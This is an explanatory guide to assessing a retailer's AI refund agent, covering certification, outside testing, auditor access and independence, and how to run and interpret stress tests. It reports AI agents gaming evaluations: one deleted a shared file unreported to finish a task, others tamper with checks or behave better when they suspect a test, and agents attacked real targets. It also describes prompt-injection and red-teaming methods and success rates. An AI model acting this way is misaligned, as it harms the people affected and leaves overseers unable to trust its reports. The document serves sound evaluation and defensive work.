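| Past incidents | A procedure for communicating them | Resilience controls the vendor reports | Major incidents and the response |
| Power to stop a release | Assigned responsibilities | Governance controls the vendor reports | How the developer governs risk |
| Updates | Follow-up audits of the management system | New answers, if the vendor files them | A new edition twice a year |

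The certificate and the questionnaire cover management processes. So does most of the index, though a small part covers the behaviour of models, but not of the products built on them. Kim and colleagues argue that an assessor needs evidence of both processes and behaviour, because each is incomplete. They tried this on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's system for allocating housing assistance, combining interviews with a review of data, models and test results. They did not try to establish that better processes lead to better behaviour, which they treat as a widely accepted premise. The premise is plausible, but a retailer should be reluctant to rely on it for refunds when it could test how the product handles them.

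### What outside testers measured in Singapore

A pilot in Singapore provides the best public record of what such tests involve. In February 2025 the AI Verify Foundation and its parent agency began matching companies that used generative AI with specialist testing firms. The foundation reports that 16 firms tested 17 applications, nearly all already in use. The rules excluded checks of process compliance and required an outside company to test the whole application, not only the underlying model.

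The companies chose which risks to test, and most cared about accuracy. Compliance with industry rules came next, along with offensive content, and far fewer companies were concerned about security or the disclosure of private data. Testers then chose a way to measure each risk. The AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* gives examples. For a hiring tool, the testers compared results by sex and race. For Changi Airport's chatbot, they measured the share of refused questions that it should have answered. For a road-safety chatbot, they checked its answers and citations against the source documents.

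Testers used ready-made benchmarks on only five of the 17 applications, compared with ten for simulations of unusual situations, nine for data specific to the application and seven for red teaming. The most common difficulty, reported for 13 applications, was getting suitable test data. The retailer could reduce this problem by supplying old refund requests, with customers' names removed, and a few forged receipts that its staff have caught.

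Some testers also checked an application's intermediate steps. At Changi General Hospital, an AI system read medical reports and recommended when patients should return for follow-up. The testers compared its recommendations with a doctor's, checked the facts it had extracted, and applied the published guideline to those facts to see what recommendation followed. This can show whether a wrong recommendation came from a misread report or a misapplied rule. An assessor of the refund agent could similarly distinguish a misread receipt from a misapplied refund policy, which the vendor would have to fix in different ways.

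The pilot case closest to the retailer's was a customer-service chatbot from the Malaysian market, built by the company Fourtitude. According to the AI Verify Foundation, the testing firm AIDX took 68 questions from Fourtitude on sensitive subjects, mainly culture, race and religion, and applied ten attack methods to each, making 680 attacks. Fourtitude had also listed accuracy as a priority, but nobody tested it during the pilot. A similar report on the refund agent could be sound and still omit whether the agent pays the right customers. AIDX also found the share of successful attacks hard to interpret without a comparison, so it ran the same tests on the underlying model.

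Readers can't learn from the pilot how safe any of these products are, because the organisers did not ask for the results and the chart published for Fourtitude's chatbot is deliberately disguised. The pilot does show buyers roughly how much work the tests involved. Most testers used a few hundred test cases, and many projects took the two sides a combined 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks. At an assumed rate of $200 an hour, the retailer's hypothetical $60,000 would pay for 300 hours, so the retailer should expect a considerably deeper test than most of these.

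The pilot is now a permanent programme, which had supported tests of 30 applications by May 2026. One was a retail chatbot that answers customers only from approved FAQs, according to the AI Verify Foundation. Vendors may mention taking part as a selling point, but the foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) explains that results stay between the company and its tester and that regulators are not expected to certify anything. The retailer should therefore ask for the test report.

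### The retailer's file

In this invented example, the vendor sends the retailer an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for "development and support of customer-service software", a completed questionnaire, a laboratory report from March, a draft contract, and logs from dates the retailer picked. The retailer also tries out the agent for a day.

| Question | What the retailer found | Verdict | With the certificate alone |
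|---|---|---|---|
| Model, version, tools and data | An export from the live agent; the laboratory had tested a version that could not pay refunds | Answered | Open |
| Action without a human | Employees approve refunds over $200, but the agent paid $600 in three parts | Answered, with a fault | Open |
| Failures | 300 attacks in the laboratory, none on the refund tool | Open | Open |
| Customers' data | The vendor deletes email after 30 days; nothing about the model's developer | Half answered | Mostly open: procedures may exist |
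| Past incidents | "None" in the questionnaire; 14 refunds to the wrong customers in the logs | Contradictory | Mostly open: a procedure may exist |
| Power to stop a release | The head of security postponed a version in May; the retailer can switch off refunds | Answered | Mostly open: someone may be responsible |
| Updates | Five days' notice in the contract, and no new test | Half answered | Open |

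At most, the certificate makes it more likely that someone at the vendor is responsible for data and incidents, which helps when the retailer needs a person to call.

The contradiction over incidents may be innocent, since the vendor reversed all 14 refunds within a day and may count only events that cost a customer money. The retailer should still get a written explanation and trust the questionnaire's other answers a little less. The vendor can fix the split refunds by capping the total per customer per day, and the retailer's lawyers can add contract terms covering the model developer's data retention and a right to retest. No document will show how the refund tool holds up under attack, so somebody outside the vendor has to attack the live version of the agent, with the refund tool connected to fake money.

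## Choosing an assessor: access, independence and payment

The retailer now needs an outside laboratory to attack the live refund agent. Choosing one is hard because, as Shea Brown of BABL AI told Fathom, clients can't tell from the outside which firms are equipped for such work. But before signing, the retailer can find out how much the assessor will see, what ties the assessor has to the vendor, and who pays.

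### Four levels of access

An assessor with limited access has to take a lot on trust. Brundage and colleagues used this idea to define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers. The costs in the table are their rough estimates, and the last column gives their view as of January 2026.

| Level | What the assessor sees | What it takes on trust | Time and cost | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
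| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of one system from the outside, with safety filters on or off; the model's reasoning text; a few internal documents | Nearly everything the company tells it | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Yes |
| AAL-2, moderate | Parts of the model's inner workings, samples of training logs, decision records, past incidents, staff in several departments | The samples are representative, and the company isn't actively deceiving it | Months; $1 million or more | By early to mid-2026 |
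| AAL-3, high | All models in full, training data, any system or decision, safety-related internal messages | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Years; several million dollars a year | Very difficult; perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections, by several separate teams | Nobody has found a wholly new way to cheat | Continuous; several million dollars a year | No; perhaps late 2027 |

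Each higher AAL lets an assessor check more of a developer's claim that it tests every model for hacking ability before release. At AAL-1 the assessor runs its own hacking tests on the versions the company hands over. It may find a dangerous ability, but it can't tell whether the company ran its own tests or whether customers get the same model. At AAL-2 it repeats a sample of the company's tests, reads the release records, and compares statistical fingerprints of the tested and deployed models. This can expose sloppiness and cherry-picked results, but the company could still train another model in secret. At AAL-3 the assessor tracks the company's computing power, so a large hidden training run would leave some of it unaccounted for. AAL-4 has to work even if the company forges its computing records, so it relies on evidence from the hardware itself. Brundage and colleagues have arms control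 treaties in mind for this level.

"Frontier AI Auditing" recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. AAL-1 is a modest minimum because some other professions wouldn't call such an engagement an audit, and its conclusions soon go out of date.

Even AAL-1 would cost at least five times the retailer's $60,000, and the AAL scale is for companies that train models. But the retailer can still ask, for any proposal, what the laboratory would have to take on trust. A laboratory that gets only a login has to trust that the vendor supplied the version customers use. Even with a configuration record and logs, the laboratory can't look inside the underlying model, because the vendor rents it.

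The right access also depends on the task. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an assessor that repeats a developer's tests may need a nearly identical model and the exact prompts and scoring rules, while one that reviews the developer's safety reasoning needs comprehensive documents. The refund laboratory, for example, needs a working refund tool far more than the minutes of the vendor's risk committee.

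### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Six METR employees have office space and company hardware at Anthropic, and they have roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. The arrangement seems to go beyond AAL-2 in places but falls short of AAL-3, which would let an auditor examine anything.

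Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval.

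OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September 2026. The agreements that OpenAI announced in November are narrower, and each of the four assessors has different terms. Apollo Research will examine whether models try to subvert their developers' control, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training. Transluce, a nonprofit, gives the fullest account of any of the agreements in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and states that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

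| Arrangement | What the assessor sees | Limits on what it publishes |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Most of what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, six people for four months | Selected models, including unreleased ones, training data, monitoring systems, approved staff | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information; remarks by staff need OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |
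| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks | A handful of models, selected internal tests, many transcripts, safety documents | OpenAI can request redactions; Transluce can't publish results on unreleased models |

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that no standards exist yet for this work. Still, an employee worried about a launch is unlikely to say so once OpenAI has joined the conversation.

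Assessors also need time to use their access. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated. They had six days on site in total. Faced with more material than they could read, they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output one of them described as often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

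### Who controls the report

As late as October 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators could publish, according to people familiar with the talks quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions, and ten days later it announced METR's terms, which include no veto. The companies reasonably fear for their trade secrets, but a trade secret, such as how a company trained a model, can also be evidence that the model is dangerous.

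Redaction is the mildest form of control if the assessor can describe what is missing. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. METR can publicly question Anthropic's redactions without revealing what they cover. Transluce will report what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees the company.

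A company may also want to delay a report. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before findings are published. That makes sense when a report would show attackers a method that still works. Without a deadline, however, a company can hold back a report until after the launch it should have influenced.

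The rule on staff remarks is more troubling. If an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that a team skipped a test, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. The rule protects OpenAI against remarks based on a misunderstanding or a grudge, but it also lets the company decide whether to confirm evidence against itself. Apollo may say that OpenAI declined to confirm something, so readers would at least know there is a gap.

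### Ties between the assessor and the company

Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it. Accenture might pass that test because it is far too large to need Anthropic's fees, but the two companies have a joint business, so Accenture could still lose by offending Anthropic. Goodfire's position is also awkward because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, which looks a lot like contract work to Mowshowitz. OpenAI also reportedly considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned the idea down, which counts in its favour.

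Other professions use a rule of thumb that a client supplying more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's yearly fees threatens the auditor's independence. If the retailer's laboratory earns $2 million a year, the retailer's $60,000 is 3% of its income. But if $400,000 of that income comes from consulting for the vendor, a harsh report on the refund agent puts a fifth of the laboratory's income at risk. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to keep auditing strictly separate from consulting, though they suspect that the usual percentages may be too strict for frontier AI, where there are so few clients. AIUC raises the same concern about independence because it tests, certifies and insures.

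People also move between developers and assessors. An assessor who hopes for a job at the developer has a reason to be lenient, and a former engineer may have to judge a friend's work. Cooling-off periods in both directions address this, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists them among its protocols. But a long ban would exclude many of the few people who understand these systems. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting recent employees work on a narrow technical task under a lead auditor who has no such ties. They also suggest having the lead auditor sign the findings, which has improved results in financial auditing.

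The developers also worry that an assessor who moves between labs could take secrets to a rival. A Reuters report carried by The Indian Express described two proposals: lab employees would observe embedded assessors at work, and an assessor embedded at one lab couldn't work at another at the same time. Both would weaken the assessment. Observers would learn what the tests are, so the company could prepare for them, and an assessor with only one large client couldn't afford to lose it.

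A vendor can also shop for a lenient report, even if every assessor is honest. Suppose each of several laboratories has a 20% chance of missing a serious fault in the refund agent. If the vendor hires one laboratory, it has a 20% chance of an undeserved clean report. If it hires up to three in turn and shows customers only the first clean report, its chance rises to 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. With up to five, it is 67%. This assumes that the laboratories' mistakes are unrelated. If they all use similar tests, they miss the same faults, so shopping helps the vendor less. The retailer should therefore ask the vendor to name every assessor that has examined the agent in the past two years, including any it dismissed before they finished.

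### What credit ratings show about issuer-pays

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay its debt. Investors rely on the rating, but under the issuer-pays model the borrower chooses the agency and pays the fee. An agency that rates one bond harshly may lose the borrower's next bond to a rival.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, cite two studies of credit ratings that support this concern. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged complex bundles of debt more accurately than its business-oriented ratings team, and that the gap between the two teams predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid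 agency plausibly had more business at stake. Neither study randomly assigned who paid, so other differences could explain part of the pattern, but both are consistent with the concern.

In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the credit rating agencies that required borrowers to pay upfront. This made it harder for borrowers to withhold the fee until they liked the rating, but most of the problem remained because the agencies still wanted the borrowers' next deal.

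Issuer-pays has lasted partly because it is practical. The assessed company controls access to its own systems, it can pay once for an assessment that serves all its customers, and everyone can read the result. Any replacement has to offer similar advantages.

### Random auditors in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to test a replacement. Since 1996 Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to undergo a yearly environmental audit, and each plant chose and paid its auditor. The regulator recertified auditors every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and an inaccurate report could cost an auditor its certification. But plants could buy an audit for $200 to $300, often less than the cost of measuring the pollution, which suggests that auditors didn't take some of the readings.

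All 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions took part. The researchers randomly chose half of them for a new system and left the others under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
3. An independent technical agency repeated a random 20% of the readings. It arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit.
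4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeated ones.

Late in the second year, the agency also repeated readings at some of the plants under the old system. Auditors there had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit, and many of the false figures were just below it. Under the new system, that share fell by 23 percentage points, to about 6%. On average, auditors under the old system had reported pollution 0.30 standard deviations too low (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary), and the new system closed 50% to 70% of that gap.

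Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one. The incentives therefore affected their reporting, and the result doesn't depend on the new system having attracted more honest firms.

Plants under the new system also became cleaner. About six months after the last audit visit, a separate survey found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. Better reports reduced pollution because the plants expected the regulator to act on them.

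The researchers introduced the four parts as one package, so they can't say how much each contributed, though other evidence suggests that paying for accuracy helped on its own. They also warn that the result may not carry over to other sectors. A second agency can measure the same chimney and expect a similar number, and a second laboratory can repeat the attacks on the refund agent and compare how many succeed. A judgement that a developer's leaders take safety seriously would be much harder to recheck, which is an important way AI assessment differs from measuring chimneys.

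### Who else could pay

If the retailer pays the laboratory, the laboratory works for a client that suffers if the test misses a fault. But the vendor still controls access and has less reason to grant it freely. If 20 retailers each buy a $60,000 test of the same agent, they spend $1.2 million on largely the same work, and if each waits for another to go first, nobody tests it. Buyers can also be biased, since a retailer that has already announced its launch date may want a clean report as much as the vendor does.

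A pooled fund comes closest to the Gujarat system. The 20 retailers could each contribute $3,000, and the fund would choose the laboratory. A flat fee gives the laboratory no reward for investigating more than it must, so the fund would also need to recheck some assessments. Rechecking one in five at $20,000 each would raise the average cost of an assessment by $4,000, or less than 7%. Somebody would have to run the fund and keep the vendors from capturing it. Random assignment also needs a good supply of qualified assessors. There may be dozens for a refund agent but only two or three in some areas of frontier AI, where choosing at random would change little.

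An insurer can lose money if the assessment misses a fault that its policy covers, and it can use the same test for many customers. But it has little reason to look for faults that will cause losses only after the policy ends. It may also keep the findings private and use them to raise the premium, which would give the customer a reason to hide problems from the assessor.

Government testers don't depend on fees from the companies they assess, but they face political pressure and struggle to hire experts. Their main advantage is that a law can give them access that a company would refuse to a private firm. Taxpayers might reasonably object to funding a check from which a company profits. A levy on developers would answer that objection, and officials could then assign the assessors, as the November proposals in California suggested. Governments are unlikely to test small deployments, such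 as one shop's refund agent.

An assessor can also rely on donors and refuse the company's money. Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI, which supplies only computing, equipment and workspace. But Transluce hopes to return in early 2027 for a larger assessment with deeper access, and OpenAI will decide what it sees. Brundage and colleagues worry that an assessor in this position may soften its findings to keep its access, even though its pay doesn't depend on them. In January they called for progress on alternatives to company-paid audits by the end of 2026. Anthropic's plan to fund Accenture directly suggests that the industry has made little progress.

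For the refund agent, the retailer should probably pay, and share the cost with other customers if it can find any. If the vendor insists on paying, the retailer should at least choose the laboratory and receive its report directly.

### The engagement letter

An engagement letter is the contract that sets the terms of an assessment. Assessors of frontier AI mostly work under confidential contracts negotiated case by case. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group that sets standards for evaluators, has published minimum conditions, AEF-1, that require assessors to disclose conflicts of interest and forbid fees that depend on the result. The vendor must also sign the retailer's letter, because otherwise the laboratory would be attacking another company's system without permission. The terms below are suggestions, and the retailer could adjust the numbers.

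- **Scope.** The letter names the agent's version, model, tools and data, and the question to answer: can an outsider obtain a refund that the retailer's rules forbid?
- **Access.** The vendor supplies the live configuration, a refund tool connected to fake money, and logs from dates that the laboratory picks. If the vendor refuses something without a good reason, the laboratory reports the refusal and counts it against the vendor, as financial auditors do.
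- **Methods.** The laboratory chooses the attacks. The vendor doesn't see them in advance or watch the tests.
- **People.** A named lead assessor signs the report. The vendor can object to a team member only in writing, and only over security, confidentiality or a conflict of interest.
- **Conflicts.** The laboratory discloses its income from the vendor, any shares its staff hold and any talks about jobs. It does no consulting for the vendor for 12 months afterwards.
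- **Fee.** The retailer pays a fixed sum, half of it in advance, whatever the result. The price includes one retest after repairs.
- **Corrections.** The vendor has ten working days to point out factual errors in the draft. It can't change the conclusions.
- **Urgent faults.** The laboratory tells the retailer and the vendor on the day it finds a way to steal money. Any wider publication waits for the repair, but for no more than 45 days.
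- **Redactions.** The vendor can remove trade secrets, personal data and working instructions for an attack. The report marks each gap and explains whether it weakens a conclusion.
- **Readers.** The retailer can show the full report to its insurer and business clients. The vendor can't quote the favourable parts alone.
- **Expiry.** The letter lists the changes that end the report's validity, such as a new underlying model or a new tool.
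- **Liability.** The letter states what the laboratory owes if it does careless work, and requires it to carry professional insurance.

The liability term will probably take the longest to negotiate. Fathom found that the question of who is liable when a system passes an assessment and later causes harm remains almost entirely unresolved, and Brown would like to see insurance designed specifically for AI assessors. A laboratory will want to cap its liability at its fee, as software vendors do. It would then owe at most $60,000 of a $2 million loss, so the retailer has good reason to ask for a higher cap and should expect to pay something for it.

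## Running a stress test and reading its numbers

The retailer's laboratory must test whether an outsider can get a refund that the rules forbid. It chooses the failures to look for, builds tasks, decides how hard to attack, repeats the attacks, grades the results and reports how uncertain they are. Each choice affects the number, so the retailer needs to know all of them before it can use a result such as "the agent resisted 98% of attacks".

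Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on December 1, 2026, is a useful public example. The Pittsburgh security company writes its own safety tests, runs them on new AI models and publishes the results. The tracker covers 17 benchmarks and has reports on 78 models. Because Gray Swan tests models and not the products built on them, the retailer could learn something about the model inside its agent from the tracker, but not how the vendor set up the refund tool.

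### Choosing the failures and building the tasks

The retailer should rank failures by what they would cost. Theft through hidden instructions or forged receipts comes first because it could cause the $2 million loss. Leaked customer records and refunds to the wrong people come next. The list should also include failures that need no attacker, such as reward hacking, which buyers easily overlook. Reward hacking means cheating to score well on a task without doing it. If the vendor judges its agent by how quickly it closes complaints, the agent could score well by refunding everyone who complains.

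Gray Swan measures reward hacking with 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and runs each variant of a scenario five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). The seven best-ranked of the 20 models tested were all from OpenAI or Anthropic.

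| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| SpaceXAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Good tasks include the shortcuts available in real work. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 frontier models tasks in which they could skip a verification step, infer the answer from nearby information or tamper with the check on their work. In the refund test, the agent might be able to mark a receipt as checked without opening it. The laboratory should also mix attacks with honest requests, because otherwise an agent that refuses every request would get a perfect score.

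Somebody should solve each task by hand before the agent tries it. ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark that OpenAI ran in July 2026, contained many tasks that were accidentally impossible. Ajeya Cotra of METR told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the benchmark's developers put the share at roughly 30% to 40%. An impossible task makes an agent look less capable than it is, and may also lead it to cheat.

Finally, the tasks must stay secret. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers don't train on them, though this also prevents outsiders from checking whether the items are good. The retailer can check its own laboratory's tasks by reading them after the test.

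### Setting the attacker's budget

The attack success rate is the share of attacks, or of series of attacks, that make a system misbehave. The rate for single attacks can be far lower than the rate for series of 15, so the number means little without knowing how many attempts the attacker had. The tracker uses single-attempt rates for misuse of chemical and biological knowledge and published 15-attempt rates for prompt injection.

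Results also depend on whether an attack comes in a single message or over a conversation. When Cisco, the networking company, tested both, attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.74% of the time in single messages and 24.68% of the time in conversations. For Gemini 3 Pro, the rates were 18.10% and 73.35%. Nova Lite, however, resisted attacks better in conversations, where their success rate was almost 35 percentage points lower. A thief can reply to the refund agent's emails, so the laboratory should test both forms.

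The results also depend on who the attackers are. In Gray Swan's public contest of November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, and 2.8% of the messages broke a model's safeguards. Only 1,179 of the participants, about one in four, succeeded, so a laboratory with two testers could easily have picked two who would have failed. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the best attacker in the original contest was a Melbourne lawyer, so the retailer shouldn't assume that only programmers can attack it.

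The retailer should base the number of test attacks on what a thief could gain. Emails cost almost nothing to send and the agent pays out cash, so a thief would plausibly try hundreds of times. Twenty attack ideas, with up to 15 rewordings of each, would be a reasonable start.

### Repeating and grading

An AI agent may refuse the instructions in a malicious email on one run and follow them on the next. An attack that works one time in five has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row (0.8⁵). Five runs are therefore enough to find attacks that usually work, but they can miss attacks that work only occasionally.

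The laboratory must then decide what counts as a success. For the refund agent, the best evidence is the record of fake money paid out at the end of the run. Snyk's *How We Evaluate Model Risk* explains that checking only an agent's next action is not enough, because the harmful action may come three steps later or through a different tool. For example, the agent could refuse a refund and then issue it while closing the ticket.

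In a 2025 contest, Gray Swan counted an attack only if a panel of judges found that it succeeded in every test case, and about 7% of submissions passed. This rule is a sensible way to find reliable attacks, but it would be too strict for the retailer, since a thief who succeeds once in ten tries still gets the money.

Laboratories often use another AI model as the judge, because reading thousands of transcripts takes people too long. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) checked AI judges against human reviewers on programming tasks and found them highly effective when the cheating was unambiguous. AI did worse with the messier evidence from the Hugging Face attack, where the investigators' AI agents repeatedly left things out, according to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026). A person should therefore decide the ambiguous cases and recheck a random sample of the runs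 that the AI judge passed. The agent under test may also cheat the test, so the laboratory has to keep the scoring files out of the agent's reach. NIST has published an explainer on this problem.

### From 15 attempts to 1,000 emails

Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best on the tracker's prompt-injection benchmark. Attackers compromised it 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, compared with 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. That low rate is less reassuring for the retailer's agent, which will read far more than 15 hostile emails.

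Suppose that every attempt has the same chance of success, p, and that the attempts are independent, so the result of one doesn't affect the next. The chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

For Gemini 4 Argon, the calculation runs as follows:

1. 1 − (1 − p)^15 = 0.023, so (1 − p)^15 = 0.977.
2. The 15th root of 0.977 is about 0.99845, so p is about 0.16% per attempt.
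3. Over 1,000 attempts, the chance that all fail is 0.99845^1,000, or about 21%. The chance of at least one success is therefore about 79%.

The same method gives Nemotron a success rate of about 17% per attempt, so a thief would need about six emails on average to succeed.

The retailer's loss depends on how much a thief gets from each successful attack. If the agent can pay no more than $200 without an employee's approval, 1,000 emails would bring a thief 1.6 successes on average, worth at most about $320 in total. Without a limit, one success could be worth thousands. The limit may protect the retailer better than switching to a slightly more resistant model.

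### When the attempts are not independent

The formula can be checked against tests that report results for more than one number of attempts. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) gives results for 1 and 15 attempts, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives them for an older model at 1, 10 and 100.

| Model | Success in 1 attempt | Budget | Formula | Measured |
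|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |

The formula's estimate is too high every time, probably because successes cluster. If 10 out of 100 set-ups fail against 31% of attacks and the other 90 never fail, a single attack succeeds 3.1% of the time on average. After 15 attempts, attackers have broken nearly all of the 10 weak set-ups and none of the others, so the success rate is about 10%, while the formula gives 38%. Clustering could also make the 79% figure for 1,000 emails much too high. If the 2.3% came entirely from a few weak set-ups and the retailer's was a strong one, all 1,000 emails might fail.

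The formula can also underestimate the risk because attempts can depend on each other, as when a thief learns from refusals. If the chance of success per attempt starts at 0.16% but rises to 1% after 100 failures, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is over 99.9%. A thief who finds an email that works will also send it again. A thousand $200 refunds would cost the retailer $200,000, so it needs a daily limit on total refunds as well as a limit on each one.

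Gray Swan collects its attacks from prize contests, so ordinary fraudsters' emails are probably weaker. The 79% is best read as a warning that a low rate over 15 attempts does not mean the agent is safe over 1,000. The laboratory can improve on the estimate by measuring the refund agent itself at 1, 15 and 100 attempts and showing how the rate rises.

### What a clean result is worth

Suppose the laboratory launches 300 attacks on the refund tool and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be 1%, since at that rate the chance of all 300 attacks failing would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Higher rates would make this result even less likely, so 1% is a reasonable upper limit. In general, if a system has no failures in n independent runs, its failure rate could be up to about 3/n, with 95% confidence. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

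| Clean runs | The rate could still be up to |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

If 1% of attacks succeed, at least one success in 1,000 hostile emails is almost certain. With 300 clean runs, the laboratory can rule out an agent that gives way to one attack in ten, but it can't rule out a 1% rate. If those runs consist of 10 emails sent 30 times each, the retailer has learned a lot about how the agent handles those 10 emails and very little about how it handles others.

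When some attacks succeed, the report should give a range for the success rate. Six successes in 300 independent runs are 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 0.9% and 4.3%. For the same reason, small differences between models are often within the range of chance. Gemini 4 Argon's rate on the prompt-injection benchmark was 2.3% and Gemini 4 Carbon's was 2.5%, and Gray Swan would need roughly 90,000 independent series of attacks on each model to reliably distinguish rates that close.

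An average can also hide a high rate in one scenario. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% for reward hacking is the mean across 25 scenarios, so the model could have cheated in 20% of the runs of one scenario and in none of the others. If that scenario resembled handling refunds, the 20% would matter more to the retailer than the 0.8%.

### Why a good score may not carry over

More runs narrow the statistical range, but they don't help if the agent behaves differently once real customers arrive.

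A model may behave better when it suspects a test. Suppose the agent pays out on 2% of attacks when it believes they are real and on none when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in half of the runs, the laboratory will measure 1%, however many runs it makes. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance. A model that thinks nothing is real may also do things that it wouldn't do to a customer. In one test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited a real website because it believed the site was part of the simulation, according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests*.

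The laboratory can make the test harder for the model to recognize by using old refund requests with realistic names, amounts and spelling mistakes. If the laboratory can see the model's reasoning text, it should report how often the text mentions a test and whether the model behaved differently in those runs. A model can suspect a test without mentioning it, which is a good reason to compare the results with logs from live use.

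The model version may change too. Schneier's attack success rates for 15 attempts are 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 30.4% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 43.9% for GPT-5.6 Luna. A vendor that moved its agent from Sol to Luna could truthfully tell the retailer that it still ran on GPT-5.6, although attackers would succeed more than twice as often. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a prompt-injection contest with 464 attackers and 13 models and found success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. They warned that fixed sets of attacks go out of date quickly, so an agent could pass last year's attacks again and still fall to new ones.

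Finally, the retailer's set-up differs from the one tested. Cisco found that switching on one model's reasoning mode lowered its attack success rate in conversations by almost 45 percentage points, with everything else the same. Changes outside the model can matter as much. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found that simple measures to harden the environment cut cheating by 88%, from about 6.5% of runs to 0.8%. It also found that models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions.

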